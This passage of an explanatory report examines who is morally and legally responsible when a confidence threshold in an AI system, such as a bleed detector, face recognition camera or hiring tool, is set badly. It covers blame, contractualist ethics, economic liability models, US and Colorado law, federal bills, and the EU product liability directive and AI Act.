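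Adjustable thresholds also raise the question of how much freedom a developer should give customers. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes AI agents that copy their users' attitudes to risk from "off-the-shelf tools" whose attitudes the developer sets or tightly constrains. A freely adjustable threshold resembles the first design, and a fixed one resembles the second. A developer who gives customers control still has some responsibility, because some settings may be too reckless to offer.

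### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators did not notice that a valve had stuck open. They thought it was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve.

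The radiologist who reads the scans between thresholds A and B is in a similar position. The record will show her name beside any bleed she overlooks, but perhaps nobody's name beside the five the software cleared automatically. Whoever chose the thresholds accepted those five misses and also made some of her lapses predictable by giving her so many harmless scans to read. Elish's evidence comes from a few prominent accidents, so it shows how blame can fall on the nearest human but not how often it does, which is a question for the experiments on blame.

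It is also possible that no one gets blamed. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. Many people might have contributed to a missed bleed, including radiologists who labelled the training scans, engineers who weighted the errors, a product manager who picked the default threshold, a hospital executive who set the staffing budget and an administrator who entered the threshold. Each could blame the others, and each might have acted reasonably given what they knew.

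A logged threshold helps with part of this, since it can prove that the software cleared a scan before the radiologist had a chance to catch the bleed. But suppose the administrator moved the threshold from A to B only because the hospital was short of radiologists. The log would contain the administrator's name but not the staffing decision, which was in a separate budget, so the administrator would become the crumple zone in the radiologist's place.

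A better record would show who approved the setting, what error rates they saw and what limits they worked under. Even then, it would not automatically divide the blame, because one person's responsibility does not shrink as another's grows. Proof that the administrator was careless would not clear the executive who left them no good option. A log also makes it easier to find somebody to blame, and investigators who stop at the first name may blame the person who is most convenient to blame.

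### Justifying a threshold to the person it harms

Knowing who chose a threshold does not settle whether the choice was wrong. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it cannot be justified by principles that no one could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, so small benefits to many people cannot be added together to outweigh a grave harm to one. Contractualists disagree about whether to assess those objections before anyone knows who will be harmed (ex ante) or in light of the harm that results (ex post).

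Suppose a miss is 40 times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm only means a needless second scan. A hospital that moves from A to B raises each patient's chance of a missed bleed by 0.15 percentage points and lowers her chance of a needless scan by 7.92 points. Multiplying 0.15 by 40 gives 6, which is less than 7.92, so B is the better bet for every patient who knows nothing special about her own risk. Of 10,000 patients, 15 will have a bleed that B misses and A would have caught.

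On the ex ante view, the hospital can justify B to all of them, including the 15. Johann Frick, defending this view in 2015, imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. If every child received the second vaccine, about a thousand would die, yet a parent who cared only about her own child could sensibly choose it. If every parent would make that choice, it is hard to see on whose behalf a government could refuse. The same reasoning explains why we may build roads and run ambulances, although we know that some people will be killed as a result.

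Defenders of the ex post view reply that these probabilities reflect only our ignorance. The hospital can predict that about 15 patients will suffer from the change, but not which ones. Each of them will suffer the entire harm of a missed bleed, not 0.15% of it. If the hospital had a list of the 15, it could not tell any of them that her delayed diagnosis mattered less than another patient's needless scan, and defenders see no reason why lacking the list should make this acceptable. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will harm someone, we should give that person's complaint its full weight, even if we don't yet know who they are.

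Each view has an awkward implication. Discounting harm by its probability seems to permit a lottery that picks one person for a lethal medical experiment, if the research lowers everyone's overall risk of death. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable at every stage, including the moment when the experimenters know whom they will kill. B passes that test because the hospital never knowingly ignores a particular patient's bleed. The ex post view could forbid ordinary activities that modestly benefit everyone else but will predictably kill someone.

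The disagreement matters most when each false alarm is trivial. If false alarms push other patients with bleeds down the queue and some of them die, some people will have equally grave complaints under either threshold, and even an ex post contractualist may choose between the thresholds by counting those people. The ex ante argument works only if the people who bear the extra risk also share the benefit. If bleeds in older patients tended to score lower, B could be a bad bet for them even if it were a good one on average. A shop that lowers its face recognition threshold gives its honest customers a higher chance of a humiliating stop and may keep most of the savings from reduced theft. It would struggle to justify that setting to a wrongly accused customer on either view.

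### Economic models of shared liability

A hospital might be right to choose B and still owe compensation to the patients it harms. Economists who study liability ask who should pay if the aim is to keep the total cost of accidents and precautions low. They usually model the deployer and the user as a single "operator" who decides whether to act on the AI's output.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which an AI advises an operator on whether to take an action that might injure a third party. The AI's answer is correct unless it hallucinates, in which case the answer is no better than a coin toss. The developer can pay to make the AI more reliable, but buyers cannot see whether the developer has done so. The operator can pay to check an answer, which exposes some hallucinations.

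A liable operator makes efficient decisions about checking and acting because it bears the full cost of a mistake. But the developer then invests nothing in accuracy, since buyers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest but weakens the operator's reason to check. The paper illustrates this with an action that benefits the operator by 4 but has a 30% chance of being harmful. A harmful action causes 20 of harm to others and a reputational loss of 4 to the operator. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. By the paper's formulas, a liable operator checks favorable answers if the AI is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Below that range it ignores the AI, and above it, it trusts the AI without checking. If the developer is liable instead, the operator never checks.

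One side's care can also substitute for the other's. When the operator's checks catch 80% of hallucinations, improving the AI saves a liable developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would if nobody checked. The better liability rule therefore depends on how accurate the AI is before any further investment. With the paper's numbers, operator liability does better when the AI is right between about 57% and 83% of the time, because checking is valuable in that range. Above 83%, developer liability does better because the gain from investment outweighs the loss of checking.

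De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable if the operator checked, and the operator liable if it didn't. This encourages too much checking, since a check protects the operator from liability as well as giving it information. Courts would need proof that the operator had checked, which a log could supply. But a log that records a click on "reviewed" may not show whether the operator looked carefully, and an operator that wants only the protection has little reason to do so.

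In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) assume instead that buyers respond to accuracy as they perceive it. If buyers judge accuracy correctly, full user liability gives the best outcome. The user takes the right amount of care, and the developer invests in accuracy because a more accurate product lowers the user's expected damages and so sells for more.

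That result breaks down when users overestimate the AI. In the model, the benefit that a user sees in an extra unit of effort is proportional to

α × (1 − perceived accuracy),

where α is the user's share of the liability. If the AI is right 90% of the time but the user believes 95%, effort seems half as valuable as it is. If the user also pays only half the damages, it seems a quarter as valuable. A user who pays nothing makes no effort at all.

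Shifting some liability to the developer can still help, because a developer who pays nothing can exploit the user's mistake. The developer has too little reason to improve accuracy if buyers barely notice improvements, and spends too much on it if they overrate them. Whether sharing liability corrects this depends on how perceived accuracy changes as real accuracy improves, which a legislature would find hard to measure. An earlier version of the model, in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022), favored making the developer liable only if its product fell below a minimum quality. The 2025 version is more cautious, partly because courts may not know the right minimum or how much the developer invested.

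The two models disagree less than they seem to. De Chiara and colleagues find that if everyone can observe the AI's accuracy, operator liability produces efficient investment and checking, as it does in Obidzinski and Oytana's model when the user is unbiased. The economic case for making the developer pay therefore depends heavily on what buyers know about the errors. Buyers can learn almost nothing about the errors from a threshold of 0.083 in a log, but they could learn much more from trustworthy error rates at several thresholds, provided that the rates hold for their own patients.

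In neither model can the operator choose the threshold, and Obidzinski and Oytana explicitly assume a decision rule that the user cannot change. The results of both models therefore apply most directly to products with fixed settings. If the threshold were adjustable and the developer were liable, a hospital could raise the threshold to reduce its radiologists' workload while the developer paid for the additional misses. The developer would then have good reason to lock the setting, even at hospitals where a local adjustment would catch more disease.

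## American law: negligence, defective design, contracts and records

American courts apply several liability rules at once, and most vary from state to state. A patient whose bleed the AI did not flag could sue the hospital for negligence and the developer for selling a defective product. The threshold would be evidence in both cases, but the jury would have to answer a different question about it in each.

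Most states treat a hospital as a service provider, so it is liable for its own negligence but not for defects in the products it uses. The developer can face claims for both negligence and product defects if its software counts as a product, which courts long doubted. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that FDA clearance of a device based on its similarity to an older one does not generally block claims under state law. The FDA cleared the bleed detector from 2023 on that basis.

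### Attacking the threshold

In a negligence case, the plaintiff argues that a reasonable hospital would have used threshold A instead of B. The Hand formula is one way to compare the two. The jury can also consider how the hospital chose its threshold. A hospital that never asked for the error rates, or never revisited its setting after becoming a trauma center, may have been careless even if B was defensible. The plaintiff would still have to show that a careful hospital would have chosen a threshold that caught this bleed.

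The hospital might reply that every other hospital uses the same default. A similar defense failed in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), where Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for lacking reliable radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. Malpractice law is more lenient toward doctors, who usually meet the standard of care by following accepted practice. A hospital would therefore prefer to call its threshold a medical judgment, while a plaintiff would argue that setting it was an administrative decision.

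A court may never consider the threshold. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, argue that courts tend to take a technology as given unless the claim is about its design, and so accept its designers' assumptions about who is responsible for what. If a family sues only the radiologist, for reading a scan too late, the court could treat the missing alert as a given rather than as the result of someone's choice of threshold.

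In product liability cases about defective design, many states follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under its test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Plaintiffs usually need an engineer to devise the alternative. If the dispute is about a confidence threshold, the alternative can be the same software with a different threshold. That costs almost nothing to build, so the parties would argue mainly about the extra false alarms it would cause.

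This makes it easy to propose an alternative with hindsight, because the patient's lawyer can find her score in the log and suggest a threshold just below it. Suppose she was one of the five patients whom both A and B miss, and a third, lower threshold would have caught her and one other. If it also raised false alarms from 990 to 2,970, there would be 990 extra false alarms for each extra bleed caught. The *Restatement* guards against such proposals by requiring a court to judge the alternative's overall safety, including any new dangers to other people.

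A developer can also be liable for inadequate warnings, for example if its manual gives a single sensitivity figure without mentioning that the software misses far more bleeds on one type of scan. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device usually has to warn the doctor and not the patient, because the doctor weighs the risks for each patient. The developer of a bleed detector could meet its duty by giving radiologists clear error rates. The rule fits badly if the software clears scans automatically, since no doctor weighs the risks for those patients, or if the warning reached only the purchasing department. A shop's security guard is not a learned intermediary, but many states relax the duty to warn buyers who already know the danger.

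A warning claim also fails if better information would have changed nothing. If a hospital's minutes show that its managers studied the error rates at both settings and picked B to reduce the workload, the minutes help the developer and hurt the hospital.

### The airbag threshold in *Wickersham v. Ford*

A lawsuit over an airbag is a useful precedent for these arguments. In February 2011 John Wickersham drove his Ford Escape through a T-intersection in a rainstorm, hit a curb and crashed into a tree. He lost an eye and lived with severe pain until he died by suicide in July 2012. His widow sued Ford, claiming that the airbag had caused his facial injuries because it deployed when it should not have, or at least deployed too late.

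A car's computer runs readings from crash sensors through an algorithm and fires the airbag when they cross a "trigger threshold". In *Wickersham v. Ford Motor Company* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, a widow challenged the design of one such algorithm. Her expert, Chris Caruso, had worked on airbags at a division of General Motors for 20 years. He testified that the designers had allowed for only 6% variation in the sensor data, too little for real crashes. He also thought that the algorithm "probably" lacked a raised threshold, which requires a more severe crash to fire the airbag as time passes. Such a threshold is used because the seatbelts tighten first in a crash, and the driver then moves forward into the space where the airbag will inflate. This agrees with the threshold formula, because a late airbag does more harm and less good, so F rises,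 M falls and the best threshold goes up.

Neither Caruso nor Ford's witness had seen the algorithm, because its owner refused to give it to either side. Ford's witness believed, from his experience and a calibration report, that the Escape did use a raised threshold. Ford argued that Caruso was merely inferring a defect from the accident. The judge disagreed, because Caruso had named two specific flaws and supported his opinion with Ford's test data. South Carolina also requires plaintiffs to present a feasible alternative design that accounts for cost, safety and function. Caruso had used both of his alternatives in earlier work, which was enough to let the jury consider them.

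A developer therefore cannot count on secrecy to defeat a claim about a threshold. But the widow had an expert who had built similar systems. In *Liability for a defectively-designed algorithm*, Muller considers that advantage decisive in getting past the "black box". A plaintiff suing over a bleed detector might have trouble finding such a witness.

The jury awarded $4.65 million and found Wickersham 30% at fault for how he had used the restraint system. On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit set aside the $2.75 million for his death because the jury instructions had not required the suicide to be foreseeable (*Wickersham v. Ford Motor Company*, 2021). The other $1.9 million stood without a 30% deduction, which would have saved Ford $570,000. In South Carolina, the injured person's negligence does not reduce damages for strict liability or breach of warranty, although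 a defendant can still argue that that negligence was the real cause of the injury. Many other states do reduce such awards. A court later held that a jury could find the death foreseeable, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter's *Plaintiff presented sufficient evidence for jury to find that car crash victim's* (2022).

On appeal, Ford did not contest the finding of a defect, so the reasoning about thresholds comes from a single trial judge applying one state's law. The threshold was also part of another company's algorithm, and no driver could adjust it.

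### When the deployer changes the number or ignores the advice

If a police force kept Amazon's default face-matching threshold of 80% instead of the recommended 99% and detained the wrong person, Amazon could point to its recommendation, but such advice is a weak defense if the developer could have made the product safer. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a warning label and mounted a tire on a wheel of the wrong size, and the tire exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the manufacturer's liability despite the warning because a safer tire design was available. A plaintiff could similarly argue that a developer who expected customers to keep the default threshold should have set a safer one.

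The developer would answer that the product had always included the safer setting. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), in which a bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm. Under that decision, the seller is not liable for leaving out the option if the buyer knows the product well, the product is reasonably safe without the option in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks. A hospital that has seen the error rates at ten settings could meet those conditions, but a corner shop that has never heard of the setting could not.

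Manufacturers are often protected when a deployer modifies their product. A hospital that moved the threshold within the range in the manual would probably not have modified the product, but one that bypassed a locked setting would have. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the same New York court rejected a design claim against the maker of a molding machine after a factory cut a hole in its safety gate. Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, it allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable safety guard, because a jury could find that the manufacturer had purposely designed the forklift for use without the guard. An adjustable threshold looks more like the removable guard. North Carolina's statutory defense for modified products, at issue in *Stark, et al v Ford Motor Company*, likewise does not cover changes that follow the manufacturer's instructions.

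Similarly, a developer generally has to plan for misuse it can foresee, and usage data make much of it foreseeable. If the developer knows from its servers that 70% of shops use a setting it considers dangerous, it can hardly argue that the next shop's use of that setting was unforeseeable.

When more than one party is at fault, juries in most states divide the blame by percentage. Suppose a patient wins $1 million, and the jury assigns 60% to the hospital that raised the threshold, 30% to the developer that supplied no error rates for the new setting, and 10% to the radiologist. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the patient loses $300,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from the hospital, which would then have to seek repayment from the others.

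Contracts can change who finally pays. Terms of use that make the customer "responsible for selecting an appropriate threshold" are evidence of who controlled the setting, but they do not bind a patient who never agreed to them. A hospital might also sign an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's losses, for any claim that arises from a setting the developer did not recommend. Courts read an indemnity narrowly when it would cover the protected party's own negligence, and Texas requires the contract to state that intention expressly. A small clinic may also be unable to pay what it promised.

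### Colorado divides the fault by statute

Colorado has written some of these rules into an AI law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which the governor signed on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and covers technology whose scores or other outputs materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law would barely affect the bleed detector, because it exempts FDA-regulated devices from its duties to keep records and notify people. Decisions a shop makes using a face recognition camera are not on the list of covered decisions.

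The section on liability applies only to suits under the state's anti-discrimination laws. Suppose a developer sells a hiring tool that scores applicants from 0 to 100, with a default cut-off of 60. If 200 women and 200 men apply, 100 women and 110 men reach 60. The employer is swamped and raises the cut-off to 85, which only 10 women and 25 men reach. This lowers a woman's chance of getting through from 91% of a man's to 40%. If a rejected applicant proves unlawful discrimination, the court must divide the fault between the employer and the developer "based on their relative fault".

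The developer is liable only to the extent that the employer's use of the tool was "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for" by the developer. If the manual recommended a cut-off between 50 and 70 and the employer set it at 85, the developer would call that an unintended use. The employer would reply that the developer had configured the tool to allow 85, since the slider ran to 100. No court has yet had to interpret the wording, but a developer that wants this defense would be wise to cap the slider.

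The act also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's own discriminatory acts. A developer cannot sell a biased default and have the employer cover the damages. The act makes an exception for unintended uses, but only if the developer gave its customers the required documentation. The parties can still buy insurance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Colorado's 2024 act had no such rules on liability and indemnities.

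A change to default settings counts as a "material update" if the developer should know that it is likely to affect the tool's performance materially. The developer must then notify deployers, and it must keep its changelogs for at least three years. Deployers must also keep records for three years, but the act does not specifically require them to log the score or the cut-off. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require deployers to disclose the score behind an adverse decision. In one example, a tenant learns that she had to pay a larger deposit because her risk score was 82 out of 100. The example does not include the cut-off, so she would not know whether she missed it by one point or 30.

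Colorado's 2024 act gave documentation more legal weight. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and presumed that they had done so if they followed the act's requirements, which for deployers included a risk-management program and regular impact assessments. It also offered a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation while following a recognized framework, such as NIST's. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the assessments. Complying with the new act is no defense to a claim under any other law. An employer that documents its cut-off might persuade a jury that it was careful, but it no longer benefits from a legal presumption that it took reasonable care.

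The 2024 act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement of the new act as suspended too, because of a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the old one. But on November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the compliance date.

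In October, the attorney general held a hearing on a revised draft of the rules. Crenshaw (2026), speaking for business, asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two allies wanted stronger rules.

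### Getting hold of the log

A plaintiff can usually obtain a threshold log. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can demand unprivileged material that is relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs, and most states have similar rules. The patient's score, the threshold in force and the history of changes would almost certainly qualify. A hospital would have better grounds to resist a demand for every patient's scores over five years, although an expert might need them to estimate how many bleeds B missed. If the developer claims that its thresholds are trade secrets, a judge can restrict who sees them rather than keep them out of the case. Either side can subpoena an outside company, though *Wickersham* went to trial without the algorithm.

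Whether attorney-client privilege protects a risk memo depends largely on why it was written. The privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If engineers compare error rates at thresholds A and B to choose a product setting, copying a lawyer on the email does not make their analysis privileged. If a lawyer requested the memo to advise on liability, it probably is privileged, but the plaintiff can still ask the engineers what error rates they found. Courts disagree about memos written for both purposes. Many protect them only if legal advice was the primary purpose, while the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has asked whether it was one of the significant purposes. The separate "work product" rule protects documents that a party prepares because it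 expects a lawsuit, so it does not cover routine testing.

Hospitals may also be able to keep a committee's debate about missed bleeds confidential, because most states protect the deliberations of committees that review the quality of care. This protection generally does not extend to ordinary records such as the log.

A company that relies on a privileged memo to prove it was careful usually waives the privilege for related material, so it cannot show the jury only the favorable pages. It has to decide whether the full explanation for choosing B would help it more than hurt it, and it often has to write that explanation years before it knows who will sue.

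Suppose the hospital switches from B to A after a patient is hurt. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the plaintiff from using the switch to prove negligence or a defect, so that defendants are not afraid to make things safer. The plaintiff can still use it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that A was not feasible. If the hospital had instead switched to A before the patient was hurt and later gone back to B, the rule would not apply, and the log would be very damaging to the hospital.

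### Missing and deleted records

Both plaintiffs and defendants must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a driver sued because his airbag had not deployed, but the car was repaired before General Motors could inspect it. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case.

In federal court, Rule 37(e) makes the penalty for losing electronic records depend on intent. If a hospital's system deletes scores after 30 days, a lawyer's letter about a missed bleed might arrive on day 20. If the hospital then carelessly lets the deletion run, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the plaintiff's case. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the score was unfavorable, or enter judgment against the hospital, only if the hospital meant to deprive her of the evidence. None of these measures applies if the information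 can be replaced. Hospitals normally keep scans for years, so an expert with the same software version could run the scan again and recover the score. A deleted email explaining why the hospital chose B would be harder to replace.

Courts cannot use Rule 37(e) to punish a hospital that never logged anything, because the rule covers only information that once existed. They can sometimes do so under other rules. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a presumption of negligence against a hospital whose missing surgical record made it hard for the patient to prove her case. The hospital had a duty to make that record, but few laws yet require hospitals to keep records of thresholds. Without such a duty, a hospital can reduce its legal exposure by keeping fewer records, but it also gives up the best proof that a patient was one of the five whom A would have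 missed too.

### Rewarding documentation or making developers pay

A safe harbor could reduce this temptation to keep quiet by giving companies some legal protection in return for their records. Texas has a narrow one. Congress has received a broader proposal, as well as a bill that takes the opposite approach.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What documentation earns |
|---|---|---|
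| Colorado's 2024 act | Replaced before it took effect | A presumption of reasonable care and a possible defense |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies from January 1, 2027 | No general defense, but developers can keep an indemnity for unintended uses |
| Texas's AI law | In force since January 1, 2026 | A possible defense against enforcement by the state |
| RISE Act | Federal bill from June 2025 | Immunity for developers when professionals use their AI |
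| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill from September 2025 | No immunity, though records can still serve as evidence |

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bans certain uses of AI, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through internal review while it substantially follows NIST's framework or a comparable one. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the defense does not apply when a patient sues for negligence. Even if it applied, a court would learn little about a threshold from compliance with NIST's framework, because the framework leaves the choice of number to human judgment.

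Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil suits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other learned professionals use their AI. In exchange, a developer would have to publish information about how its model was built and tested and how it is meant to behave, explain the model's limits to professionals, and update the documents within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

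Supporters can argue that professionals already have a duty to check their tools, and that they would at last get the information they need to do so. De Chiara and colleagues' model gives this argument some support, because it finds that operator liability works well if buyers can see how accurate the AI is. But a hospital may not be able to learn from general test results how many bleeds the software will miss among its own patients. If the threshold was fixed and the software raised no alert, immunity for the developer could leave the radiologist paying for an error she had no chance to catch. If she was not negligent either, the patient might receive no compensation.

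The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially modified or deliberately misused a system could be liable as a developer. The bill would also limit developers' use of contracts to escape liability. A hospital that only used the slider would have a good argument that it had not modified the system. The bill would therefore probably leave developers with more of the responsibility for adjustable thresholds than the RISE Act would.

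The main argument for this approach is that developers can fix a bad default for every customer at once. Courts would also judge the threshold itself, so a company could not excuse a reckless one by documenting it thoroughly. The objection is that juries would judge each threshold after seeing the one patient it failed, and plaintiffs could obtain every candid memo about expected misses. A cautious developer might then write less down, or set a very low threshold and leave hospitals to deal with the false alarms.

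Congress does not appear to have enacted either bill, and both will lapse unless it does so before its term ends on January 3, 2027. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley promoted a planned bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes another Senate draft, which combines a duty of care for AI companies with a provision to override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the provision could displace Colorado's rules for dividing fault before any court has used them.

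## European law: duties to keep records and to hand them over

A developer that keeps few records gives plaintiffs in American courts less to find, but European law is making this practice riskier. Under rules due to take effect in December 2026, courts must presume that a product is defective if the developer withholds evidence it has to disclose. The AI Act will later require many developers to record which risks they accepted.

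### Liability without fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs compensation for people injured by defective products. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A bleed detector sold earlier stays under a directive from 1985, unless an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

The 27 member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, but it is unclear which states will meet the deadline. In a state that misses it, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

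The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. The directive's recitals (its explanatory notes) extend this to software that a hospital uses through the cloud, and treat the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that anybody was careless, so a developer cannot win merely by showing that it chose threshold B thoughtfully. Its written reasons for the choice matter mainly as evidence of how safe the product was.

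A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public is entitled to expect. The patient does not have to propose an alternative design, though pointing to threshold A would help her. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and the recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A bleed detector is similar, but nobody can expect it to catch every bleed, since even A misses five in 100. The developer's test results would help a court decide whether 20 misses in 100 are too many.

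Printing those results in the manual would not be enough to protect the developer because, according to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the developer lowers its default threshold next year, the improvement alone does not prove that the old default was defective, but the patient can still use the changelog in her case.

The directive also differs from American rules that divide damages by fault. If the default was defective, the developer owes the patient full compensation even if the hospital's carelessness contributed to her injury. Only her own fault can reduce the amount, and no contract can limit what the developer owes her. The developer can then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. To support that claim, the developer would want a log showing who at the hospital saw the error rates and kept the setting.

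Many people harmed by badly set confidence thresholds cannot get compensation under the directive. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and damage to data they do not use for work at all. Financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not qualify by themselves, so a rejected loan applicant would have to claim under another law. In a recent example of this gap, reported in ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear any losses resulting from giving an AI agent their login details.

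### Evidence and presumptions

A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that people can understand. Under the recitals, this evidence includes documents that the developer has to create by compiling what it already has. A patient could therefore request a table of error rates at each threshold instead of a settings file that only an engineer can read.

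This duty applies only to the parties in the case. If the hospital holds the log and the patient sues only the developer, she has to rely on national procedural law to get it.

If the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product is defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the European Union's recitals mention products that lack a legally required logging function. It also applies if the product obviously malfunctions, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. A log can help the developer show that there was no such malfunction. If the patient's scan scored 0.05 and the threshold was 0.083, the software worked as configured, and the dispute is about the choice of threshold.

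Courts must also help a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving her case because the technology is complex. She needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. A full log weakens her claim of excessive difficulty, because it lets her expert see which thresholds would have produced an alert. But it also gives the expert much of what he needs to prove the case without this help.

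If the patient establishes a defect and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. Suppose a court finds B defective because it misses too many bleeds that A would catch. All 20 patients whose bleeds B missed could invoke the presumption, including the five whose bleeds A would also have missed. The developer can rebut the presumption in those five cases if it has the scores. Without the scores, it might have to compensate all 20.

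A developer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible to anyone at the time was not enough to discover the defect. The developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. A developer that predicted 20 misses in a memo could not use this defense, and neither could one that wrote no memo, because an ordinary test could have revealed the same number. The defense is more plausible if the defect is a rare interaction with a new scanner. Even then, the defect must have remained undiscoverable for as long as the product was under the developer's control. Control includes being able to send updates, so reports from hospitals could defeat the defense long after the sale by making the problem discoverable. Member states may keep or introduce rules that exclude the defense, though new exclusions must be limited to particular kinds of product.

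### What the AI Act puts in writing

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is meant to prevent harm and does not compensate victims. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring and many medical devices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed these duties after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A bleed detector regulated as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. Until then, a patient cannot use a breach of these duties to trigger the presumption of a defect.

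The act calls developers "providers". Its main duties that bear on thresholds are these:

| Duty | Who must act | What it can reveal about a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Developer | Foreseeable errors, test results and the risks that remain |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Developer builds the function; both keep the logs they control | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system |
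| Instructions (Article 13) | Developer | Expected accuracy and the conditions that change it |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Developer designs it; deployer assigns competent people | Who could question or override an output |
| Monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Whether it followed the instructions and reported problems |

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but gives no figure for what is acceptable. It also requires them to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", but this does not determine where to set a threshold. A developer could eliminate misses by flagging all 10,000 scans, which would produce 9,900 false alarms.

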